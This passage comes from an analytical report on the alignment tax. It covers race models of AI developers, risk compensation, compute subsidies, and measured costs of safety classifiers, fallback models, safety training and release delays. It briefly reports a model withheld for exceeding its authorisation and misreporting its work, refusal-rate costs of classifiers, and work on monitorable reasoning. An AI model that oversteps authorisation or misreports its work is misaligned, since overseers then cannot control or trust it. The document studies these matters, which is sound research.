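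Additive and proportional taxes give identical results here because capability is 1. At other capabilities the figures would differ, but each developer's safety would still move in the same direction as competitors are added, as long as the race isn't too decisive. The number of developers affects each one's best choice only through their chances of winning, which don't depend on the tax when the developers are equal. So for equally capable developers with their own resources, whether more competitors mean more risk depends mainly on how the hazards combine. The form of the tax matters more when developers differ in capability or divide a fixed pool of resources.

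High enmity can also outweigh the safety benefit of having more competitors. At enmity 1, a developer that loses the race is no worse off if a disaster happens, so a low chance of winning gives it no extra reason to be careful. If only the least careful developer's AI matters, the risk of disaster then rises from 33% with two developers to 44% with five.

For AI, the best assumption may depend on what causes disasters. If all the laboratories use similar training methods, and those methods produce dangerous systems above some level of capability, then their risks are closely linked. An extra laboratory that stays behind the frontier would add little danger, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But if disasters come from mistakes specific to each laboratory, such as a poorly secured system or a badly run test, every additional laboratory adds another chance of disaster.

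## Does cheaper safety make the race safer?

Many alignment researchers hope to lower the alignment tax because they expect developers to take more precautions when it is lower. Developers do so in the race models of the earlier sections. The table gives the safety that two equal developers choose at three tax rates, when each has capability 2, m = 4 and e = 1.

| Tax and contest | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 |
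|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proportional, ratio | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Additive, ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proportional, difference | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In every row, halving the tax rate doubles safety until both developers reach full safety. The same happens when one developer is ahead. To see why, let u = τs be a developer's sacrifice, so that its score is x − u under the additive tax and x(1 − u) under the proportional tax. Since s = u/τ, its expected payoff is

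[P × u_i + (1 − P) × (1 − e)u_j] / τ.

The tax rate only divides the whole payoff by a constant, so it doesn't change which sacrifice is best. Each developer makes the same sacrifice and has the same chance of winning at any tax rate, but a lower rate gives it more safety for that sacrifice. In the earlier difference contest with capabilities of 1.5 and 1 and an additive tax, cutting τ from 1 to 0.8 lowers the disaster risk from 39% to 24%.

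The argument also applies to the multiplicative tax with rescaling. If nobody receives the lost probability and a race that nobody wins has some value, a lower tax still raises safety, but less than proportionally.

But much depends on how research reduces the sacrifice that safety requires. Suppose a discovery gives every AI a safety of 0.2 without any sacrifice, while further precautions require as much sacrifice as before. In a difference contest with m = 4, e = 1 and an additive tax of 1, two equal developers would still choose a total safety of 0.50, because going further would require the same sacrifice as before and bring no more benefit. They would cut their sacrifice from 0.50 to 0.30 and use the difference to compete. In the matching ratio contest, with capability 1, total safety would rise from 0.33 to 0.40, an increase of about a third of the 0.2 provided by the discovery.

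Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. It can be much stronger in models where developers choose their performance.

### When developers choose performance

In the models so far, capability is fixed and developers choose how much of it to give up for safety. A developer might instead choose how powerful an AI to build, which would then determine how safe it is. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe took this approach in a 2022 working paper on what they call the safety–performance tradeoff. Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive tool with Trager's help, and describes the model in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

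In this model, a curve gives the highest performance available at each level of safety. Safety research makes the curve less steep, so a given gain in performance requires giving up less safety. Developers can respond by keeping their performance the same and becoming safer, or by increasing performance. Competition pushes them towards higher performance, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. But the model also has a performance boundary, beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. Developers at the boundary can't use the research to increase performance, so their AIs become safer.

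Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, since they are already at the boundary. If companies are fairly careful, small improvements may encourage them to be more reckless. Modeling Cooperation adds that research can raise the total risk, but only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the contest function has a particular form. The group thinks this is highly unlikely in practice.

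A simpler model, with formulas chosen here for illustration, reproduces both effects. Let the disaster risk of an AI with performance p be kp, so that its safety is 1 − kp, and let safety research lower k. Two equal developers choose p, with the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues. If one of them raises p by a small amount d, its AI becomes less safe by kd, which matters only if it wins. In a difference contest, its probability of winning rises by the fraction md/2, and each extra win is worth es. The gain and the cost are equal when

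mes/2 = k, so s = 2k/(me).

In a ratio contest, the probability of winning rises by the fraction md/(2p) instead. The condition becomes mes/2 = kp. Since kp = 1 − s, safety is s = 2/(me + 2) for any k. The table gives the disaster risk for m = 4 and e = 1, with a performance boundary at 1.

| Risk per unit of performance, k | Difference contest | Ratio contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 67% |
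| 0.67 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% |

In the difference contest, research that cuts k from 1 to 0.67 raises the disaster risk from 50% to 67%, because the developers double their performance from 0.5 to 1. In the ratio contest, the same research leaves the risk unchanged. Once k is below 0.67, developers in both contests are at the maximum performance of 1, and the risk falls in proportion to k.

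Under a proportional tax, research that makes every AI less dangerous has the same effect as general progress. Rearranging s = 1 − kp gives p = (1/k)(1 − s), which is the score of a developer with capability 1/k and a tax rate of 1. Halving the danger of every AI halves k, so it is the same as doubling every developer's capability. This makes a difference contest more dangerous and leaves a ratio contest unchanged.

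Modeling Cooperation lists three situations in which safety research still reduces the risk. One is when the research doesn't scale with performance. Suppose k is 1 in the difference contest, both developers have a performance of 0.5, and a discovery halves the danger of AIs up to that level but not beyond it. Any increase in performance would raise a developer's risk from 25% back to 50%, so both stay at 0.5 and the risk halves.

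Risk also falls when only the leader becomes safer. In the ratio contest with m = 2 and e = 1, two equal developers face a risk of 50%. If one of them halves its own k, the risk falls to about 46%, because its safer technology acts as a lead. In the remaining case, the laggard receives help while the leader is at the boundary, and risk falls because the leader can't respond by raising its performance.

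These cases matter because safety research may not reach all laboratories equally. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the probability of an AI catastrophe, raises the concern that financial incentives may lead reckless laboratories to reject even convincing safety research.

Speed can have the same effect as performance. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calibrates a model in which requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computation on safety instead of 5%, without limiting its speed, would cut the catastrophe risk from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would cut it to 4%. He therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits,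 which could lower the risk, but leaves each of them free to race.

### Making the most dangerous version safer

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find a sharper reversal in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, each state can use its best version of the technology, use a weaker one or wait. A state's knowledge has three levels, and at the third the state can use the technology without risk.

In one of their examples, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. A state below level 3 has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period. The version a step below a state's best carries a 5% risk of disaster per attempt. As the best version's risk per attempt rises, the equilibrium with the lowest overall risk changes at about 17% and again at about 20%. The overall risks in the table are calculated from the rules of their model.

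| Risk per attempt, best version | What the states do | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Both always use their best version | 5% |
| 10% | Both always use their best version | 11% |
| 16% | Both always use their best version | 17% |
| 18% | Leader holds back a step, laggard waits; both use their best version if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 25% | Both wait; both hold back a step if the laggard catches up | 4% |

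A research programme that cut the risk of the best version from 25% to 10% would almost triple the overall risk, from 4% to 11%. Even cutting the best version's risk to 5%, the same as the weaker version's, would leave the overall risk slightly above 4%.

This is because safer technology makes a state give up more of its chance of winning for each point of disaster risk it avoids by holding back. Suppose a state at level 2 gets the first attempt. If its best version carries a 25% risk of disaster, it wins 70% of the time with that version and 45% of the time with the weaker one. Using the weaker version lowers its chance of winning by 25 percentage points and its disaster risk by 20. If the best version's risk falls to 10%, the state wins 85% of the time with it, so holding back lowers its chance of winning by 40 points and its disaster risk by only 5. The state now gives up 8 points of winning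 for each point of safety, up from 1.25. Safety research has therefore raised the alignment tax rate on the choice the state actually faces.

Once one state switches to its best version, its rival is under more pressure to do the same. But as long as both states always use their best version, making that version safer reduces the overall risk. Bitter rivals use it even when it is very dangerous, so safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall risk between them than between moderate rivals.

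Stafford, Trager and Dafoe prove a similar result for two states that start level, when the weaker version is safe enough and moderately effective. In their extensions, the result also holds with more than two states, and when some risk remains even with full knowledge. These results all concern the safest equilibrium, so states that fail to coordinate on it may already be using the dangerous version.

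Their example from current policy is fully autonomous weapons. They write that major military powers have held back from fielding these weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial safety improvements might persuade governments to deploy them while the risks are still large. They suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states prefer it.

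### A tax that grows with performance

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can respond to cheaper safety by changing how much they buy as well as how they divide it. As before, X_p is the computation for performance, X_s is the computation for safety, and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster:

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

In the ratio contest between developers, if there is no disaster, a developer gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Everyone loses d if there is a disaster, and computation costs r per unit.

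The exponent θ determines how fast the tax grows with performance. If α = β = 0.5, a developer that increases its performance computation tenfold must multiply its safety computation by about 3 at θ = 0.5, by 10 at θ = 1 and by 100 at θ = 2 to stay as safe. At θ = 2, a developer that started with a tenth as much computation for safety as for performance would end up using equal amounts for both. Jensen and colleagues also allow θ to be negative, for instance if only safe systems perform well in the market. Their example is the self-driving car, which customers are unlikely to buy unless it is both capable and safe.

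Their main claim is that for identical developers, dearer computation raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, multiply both kinds of computation by c. Performance rises by a factor of c^β, so the safety odds change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ).

If θ is above α/β, the exponent is negative, and developers become less safe when they buy more of everything. A higher price makes them buy less, so they become safer. At α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1.

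The next table gives the disaster risk in equilibrium before and after the price of computation doubles. In this example, A = 10, B = 1 and d = 0.5, and either developer's AI can cause a disaster.

| θ | Price 0.1 | Price 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 29% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 13% |

Risks can only be compared within a row. Changing θ also changes how safe a given amount of computation makes an AI, by an amount that depends on the unit of performance. So the fall in risk from the top row to the bottom doesn't imply that a higher tax is safer. At θ = 1, doubling the price halves the computation that each kind of spending buys, and the odds of a disaster stay the same.

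In this model, cheaper safety means a higher A, not cheaper computation. If A doubles in the θ = 1 example and the developers don't change their spending, the risk falls from 20% to 11%. In equilibrium, they spend relatively more on performance, and the risk falls only to 14%. Risk compensation therefore offsets about a third of the benefit.

Jensen and colleagues solved their model numerically at many combinations of parameters and kept the claims that held at every combination they tested. They didn't prove that the claims hold in general.

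### Whom to subsidise

A government could also subsidise computation for only one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that a disaster would hurt the developers and that the prize doesn't grow with performance. A developer that valued a stronger AI for its own sake might use some of the subsidy to build one.

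Unless θ is low, safety at first falls as a subsidy makes one developer's computation cheaper, and rises only when that developer's advantage becomes overwhelming. If one developer is more productive than the other, the better one to subsidise depends on whose AI can cause a disaster. If only the winner's can, it is better to subsidise the more productive developer as long as θ is above −1. If either developer's can, it is better to subsidise the less productive one when θ is low and the more productive one when θ is high. In Jensen and colleagues' example, a subsidy that halves the price does more harm than good at the highest values of θ, whoever receives it.

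Helping whichever developer cares more about safety can also backfire. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is harder to achieve than its rival does. Subsidising the more worried developer is better if their beliefs differ enough, but subsidising the less worried one can be safer if the difference is moderate.

Jensen and colleagues get similar results when the cautious developer has more to lose from a disaster. Subsidizing the cautious developer may provoke the bolder one into reducing its precautions. Subsidizing the bolder developer gives it a lead that lets it take more care, and the cautious developer won't cut its own precautions much to keep up. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen writes that changing prices alone doesn't seem an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks subsidies with conditions,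 such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better.

### Do the reversals come from convenient formulas?

These reversals can also occur without power functions, which modellers like partly because they are easy to work with. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has none, states choose between a few versions with fixed probabilities of success and disaster, and the reversal happens when they switch from one version to another.

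There is also a more general argument. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, asked when better safety technology leaves everyone worse off, without assuming any particular formula. They started from the economist Sam Peltzman's suggestion in 1975 that drivers might respond to mandatory seat belts by driving less carefully. In their model, a person's payoff f depends on their own care x, on other people's average care, and on the technology t. Write f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the effect on the payoff of a small rise in each of these. Two subscripts mean the effect of one on another, so f₁₃ is how much better technology changes the value of taking extra care. In equilibrium, care changes with technology at the rate

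−f₁₃ / (f₁₁ + f₁₂).

The denominator is negative whenever the equilibrium is stable, so people take less care if and only if f₁₃ is negative, meaning that better technology makes extra care less worthwhile. Each person's payoff changes at the rate

f₃ − f₂f₁₃ / (f₁₁ + f₁₂).

The first term is the direct benefit of the technology, and the second is the effect of everyone else's change in care. If others' care benefits you and better technology reduces it, the second term counts against the first and can be larger. Hoy and Polborn say that seat belts and airbags reduce the value of care, and suggest that better brakes may increase it because an attentive driver can make more use of them. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz investigate the opposite case, where making something less safe makes people better off.

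The difference contest in the table above illustrates both terms. If each developer kept its performance at 0.5 when k fell from 1 to 0.8, it would be safer and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.30. But both raise their performance to 0.75, which lowers their safety to 0.40 and their expected payoffs to 0.20. In the ratio contest, the two terms cancel exactly.

So a reversal is possible without power functions, but whether it occurs in a particular race depends on the contest function and on how research changes the tradeoff. Jensen and colleagues' threshold also relies on power functions, which keep α, β and θ the same at every scale. A real tax might grow slowly with performance at first and quickly later, in which case more expensive computation could make developers less safe at one stage and safer at another. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments on how performance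 improves with computation, but acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety does.

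## Which form do the measured costs of alignment take?

To tell an additive tax from a proportional one, researchers would have to bring models of different strength to the same level of safety and compare what each loses. Few studies do this; most compare a single model before and after a safety measure, which gives the size of the tax but not its form. Even so, different kinds of cost seem to behave differently as models improve.

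### Costs that a developer pays once per model

Developers do some safety work once for each model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities and training it to refuse harmful requests. Leike thought that most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT didn't depend on its size, and that a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken about as much effort. That would be an additive tax on money, which takes up a smaller share of a richer laboratory's budget. But he added that an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team, so spending may still grow with size.

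Canale (2026) tried to measure this growth in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, assuming that the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target is proportional to the model's size raised to some power. If the exponent is 0, every model needs the same effort, which is an additive tax on computation. If it is 1, the effort grows in proportion to the model's size, which is a proportional tax. If it is above 1, safety takes a growing share of the budget as models get larger.

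The first estimate uses public data on eight sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. Other researchers had trained these models on simple classification tasks, such as spotting spam, then hardened them against attacks. On the spam task, the computation needed to cut the attacks' success rate to 10% grew as model size to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Hardening took about 0.3% of the pretraining computation for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. However, the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which may have inflated the computation they used and lowered the exponent.

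Canale also ran a new experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Overall, the computation needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05). The exponent was 0.48 for correcting a stated liking for things like power and wealth. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, it was 0.89, too uncertain to distinguish from 1. In the first two cases, the computation grew faster among the larger models, almost in proportion to size at the top of the range.

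So the exponents may be too low for bigger models. Canale also proves that if a developer has to correct several risks, the one with the largest exponent eventually determines the total computation they take. Suppose two corrections each take 1% of a developer's computation, with exponents of 0.5 and 1.2. When the developer uses a thousand times as much computation, the first takes 0.03% of it and the second 4%.

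These exponents are relevant to the model of Jensen and colleagues, where the computation needed for a given level of safety grows as the computation used for performance raised to the power θβ/α. An exponent below 1 means that θ is below α/β, so more expensive computation would make identical developers less safe. But Canale measured small models and narrow risks, and makes no claim about frontier systems.

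### Computation for every answer

A safety classifier is a separate AI model that screens what users ask and what the main model answers. It adds a cost to every answer, unlike a one-off test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. The researchers estimated that it added 23.7% to the computation for each answer. They based this on the cost of reading and writing text in a random sample of real queries, and assumed an efficient implementation. They also found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations.

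If each answer takes 23.7% more computation, the same chips produce 19% fewer answers. This is a proportional tax for developers whose models use the same amount of computation per answer. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his calibration, a developer of any size would make up the loss in a little under two months.

The rate fell quickly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a newer system adds only about 1% to computation. An intermediate version judged questions and answers together and more than halved successful attacks by human testers, but needed 50% more computation. The engineers then added a less compute-intensive first check, which reads the main model's internal activations and passes only suspicious conversations to the stronger classifier. In a month of use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At Gan's rate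 of growth, a 1% overhead amounts to a delay of less than three days.

All these figures come from the company that sells the models. They also don't show how the tax changes as the main model grows. A given classifier costs the same to run on a page of text whether a small or a large model wrote it, so its share of the total cost falls as the main model becomes more expensive to run. If a stronger model needs a stronger classifier, the share might stay constant or rise.

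### Falling back to a weaker model

Some safeguards reduce performance as well as use computation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5, a public model, and Mythos 5, a version with the same weights but fewer safeguards that is available to a few trusted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky topic, such as hacking, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Because the weights are the same, comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well.

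| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing software) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts switched to Opus 4.8. If those attempts had been typical, Fable 5 would have lost about a fifth of the 5.3-point gap between the stronger and weaker models, or 1.1 points, but it lost 3.7. The risky tasks may have been those where Opus 4.8 was especially weak, or changing models in the middle of a task may hurt performance. Some of the difference could also be chance.

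On a risky topic, users get the weaker fallback model's performance however good the stronger model is, so neither the additive nor the proportional formula describes this tax. Suppose the fallback can do tasks that take a person 4 hours. A developer whose best model manages 8 hours loses half of its capability on those topics, and one whose best model manages 16 loses three quarters. A developer whose best model is no better than the fallback loses nothing. A stronger developer therefore loses a larger share of its capability, until it improves the fallback or makes the classifier more precise. Anthropic did both, and by August 2026 Fable 5 was switching to the newer Opus 5.

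The measured tax can depend heavily on the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the testing company Vals AI gave the model an overall score of 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved it from second place to 94th.

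### Accuracy after safety training

Early research suggested that the tax disappears as models grow. In coding tests by Askell and colleagues (2021), the alignment prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a similar pattern for models trained with human ratings. Small models got worse on many tests, while the two large ones improved when given no worked examples and did equally well when given some.

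*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models can still have an alignment tax. It studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Three models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same base model, were each trained on 1,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, had short, fixed reasoning before each refusal, and the other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. For the first model in the table, this training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the tax was mainly lost accuracy. The table gives accuracy on GPQA and, in brackets, the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

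| Model | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% (60.4%) | 35.4% (0.8%) | 51.5% (30.8%) |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% (50.7%) | 40.4% (6.3%) | 54.6% (42.1%) |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% (29.5%) | 34.9% (1.2%) | 41.4% (30.5%) |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer, but left them no better at GPQA than the base model, which scores 40.4% without any reasoning training. The strongest model, s1.1-32B, lost 23 points, or 40% of its original score. The other two lost about 15 points each, or 27% and 30% of their scores, so neither a constant deduction nor a constant percentage fits well. The percentages also depend on what counts as zero. Guessing gets 25% on GPQA, and if only points above that count, s1.1-32B lost 69% of its score.

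SafeChain caused much smaller losses, but LIMO32B lost 8 points of accuracy and became no safer. A developer would gain by skipping that training, so the loss isn't an alignment tax in the sense of a race model. All three models are the same size, so the experiment can't test whether the loss shrinks with scale.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) varied the strength of alignment in two models of similar size. At the stronger setting, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.2% to 65.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while Llama 3.1-8B fell from 57.0% to 54.7%. Qwen, the better model, lost about a fifth of its score, and Llama lost about a twenty-fifth. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen lost 2 points and Llama none, and both improved on a test of truthfulness. This is only weak evidence that the tax grows with capability, because it comes from two models made by different companies.

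The race models also assume that the tax rises with the level of safety. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) supports this for training on human ratings, finding that models lost more of their other abilities as they earned higher ratings. Of the remedies it tested, averaging the model's weights from before and after the training gave the best trade-off.

Surveys disagree about whether such losses are inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence doesn't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable, partly because the studies measure different things. The second view seems better supported, given how much the losses vary with the training data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026)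 lists several methods for reducing the tax, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes another method, and counts the tax as zero whenever accuracy doesn't fall.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable so that people can monitor it might also make the model less capable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked monitorability and capability while reasoning models were trained, and found only a weak and inconsistent link between them. In Qwen3-4B, for example, reasoning became harder to monitor as the model improved at mathematics, but easier as it improved at coding. One small model trained only to follow instructions became highly monitorable but much less capable. These results don't establish a general tax on readable reasoning or show what form one would take.

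### Why the tax might shrink in larger models

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a theoretical reason why the tax might disappear with scale for some abilities but not for others. The paper contains no measurements. It starts from the hypothesis that a language model represents a concept as a direction in its d-dimensional activation space, where d is the model's width. Young assigns one direction to safety and one to each capability.

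Alignment training shifts the activations by a limited distance B. The gain in safety is the component of the shift along the safety direction, and the change in a capability is the component along that capability's direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, the developer can use all of B for safety without affecting the capability.

If the safety and capability directions are instead 60° apart, Young's tax rate is cos² 60°, or 0.25, which is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies along the capability direction. A developer that wants to leave the capability unchanged can use only the perpendicular part, so the most safety it can gain is B√(1 − 0.25), or about 87% of B.

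This rate measures how entangled safety and capability are, but not whether the entanglement is harmful, because squaring removes the sign. The rate is the same whether the safety and capability directions are 60° or 120° apart, but moving towards safety raises the capability at 60° and imposes a tax by lowering it at 120°. Young writes that at a rate of 1 any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but with a single capability this is true only if the two directions are opposite.

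The effect of scale comes from crowding. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it can't make all unrelated concepts perpendicular. If the directions are random, the squared overlap between safety and an unrelated capability averages 1/d. With m′ unrelated capabilities, these accidental overlaps add about m′/d to the tax rate. Other capabilities overlap with safety because of what they involve, and this overlap remains in a model of any width. Calling the irreducible part T₀, the total is approximately

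T₀ + m′/d.

For example, if T₀ is 0.05 and m′ is 400, the tax rate is 0.25 at a width of 2,000, 0.15 at 4,000 and 0.06 at 40,000. But larger models also learn to do more things. If m′ grew twentyfold along with the width, from 400 to 8,000, the rate would still be 0.25 at a width of 40,000. The accidental part vanishes only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width.

Young's examples of irreducible overlap are persuasive writing, which uses the same understanding of a reader's beliefs as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, where knowing how to make useful compounds also means knowing how to make dangerous ones. Young suggests testing the theory by measuring the tax on each task in models of increasing width. If the tax keeps falling, scaling can solve the problem, and if it levels off, the conflict lies in the task itself.

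The theory doesn't settle whether the tax is additive or proportional. Young scales every capability direction to length 1, which discards the information about how many points or hours of capability a shift removes. The theory also covers only small shifts and average behaviour, and Young expects a higher tax for safety that has to withstand deliberate attacks.

The early results on small and large models fit Young's theory, but they would also fit many other explanations. Young also argues that alignment harms reasoning more because reasoning shares machinery with judgements about safety, but acknowledges that any theory with an adjustable angle could fit the known results. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that wider models and better training data reduce or remove the tax, and that it vanished between two generations of Qwen models of similar size. But the paper infers the tax from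 how abilities and internal components vary together, so it doesn't directly test Young's formula. If data can remove the tax at a fixed size, the tax doesn't depend on size alone.

### Costs in time

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. OpenAI keeps some of its investment because it can train later models from the same base, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release.

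A delay of fixed length can be a proportional or an additive tax, depending on the scale used to measure capability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, falling two weeks behind reduces a developer's time horizon by about 8%, whether that horizon is 8 hours or 800, so the tax is proportional. On Epoch AI's index, the same delay lowers the developer's score by about half a point at any level, so the tax is additive.

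The length of the delay may depend on capability. OpenAI's early delays shrank as the team reused its tools, but Leike expected current methods to stop working once models did tasks that people struggle to check. Origo traces GPT-6.1 Astra's problems partly to an improvement, since OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not to give up easily. If such improvements make a model more likely to fail its safety tests, stronger developers will face more delays.

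A safety test that can stop a release is the closest real example of a multiplicative tax. But the formula assumes that the chance of a release being stopped doesn't depend on capability, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason to doubt that.

Developers can exchange one kind of cost for another, for example by accepting a temporary loss of performance on one subject to avoid delaying a whole release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Several weeks after the launch, it cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

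### From a weaker model to a lost race

None of these studies measures how safety affects a developer's chance of winning, which a race model needs. There also seems to be no published estimate of how the 2026 pauses or the cancelled release affected OpenAI's position. Bloomberg's analysts argued that delays and retraining are more costly when rivals already sell comparable models, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026). This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that some of the lost chance goes to competitors, which is the assumption that makes a multiplicative tax matter in a race.

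Rankings come closest to direct evidence. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Including the tasks that the safeguards rerouted to Opus 4.8 changed the figures to 22.0% and 24.0%. The safeguards widened the gap from 1 to 2 percentage points, but a benchmark ranking doesn't measure a company's share of customers, let alone its chance of building a decisive AI first. Comparing careful and careless companies wouldn't settle the question either, because they also differ in money, staff and products.

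Without such evidence, the effect of a measured tax depends on the assumed decisiveness of the race, m. If two equal laboratories compete in a ratio contest where capability is proportional to effective computation, and only one bears the 23.7% overhead of the first classifiers, that laboratory's chance of winning falls from 50% to 45% if m is 1, and to 11% if m is 10. With the 1% overhead of the newer system, its chance stays above 47% for both values of m.

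Gan's calibration implies that a two-week pause would lower a laboratory's odds against each rival by about 3.5%, and a three-month delay by about 21%. These figures depend on his illustrative value for decisiveness, which nobody has estimated from the outcomes of real races.
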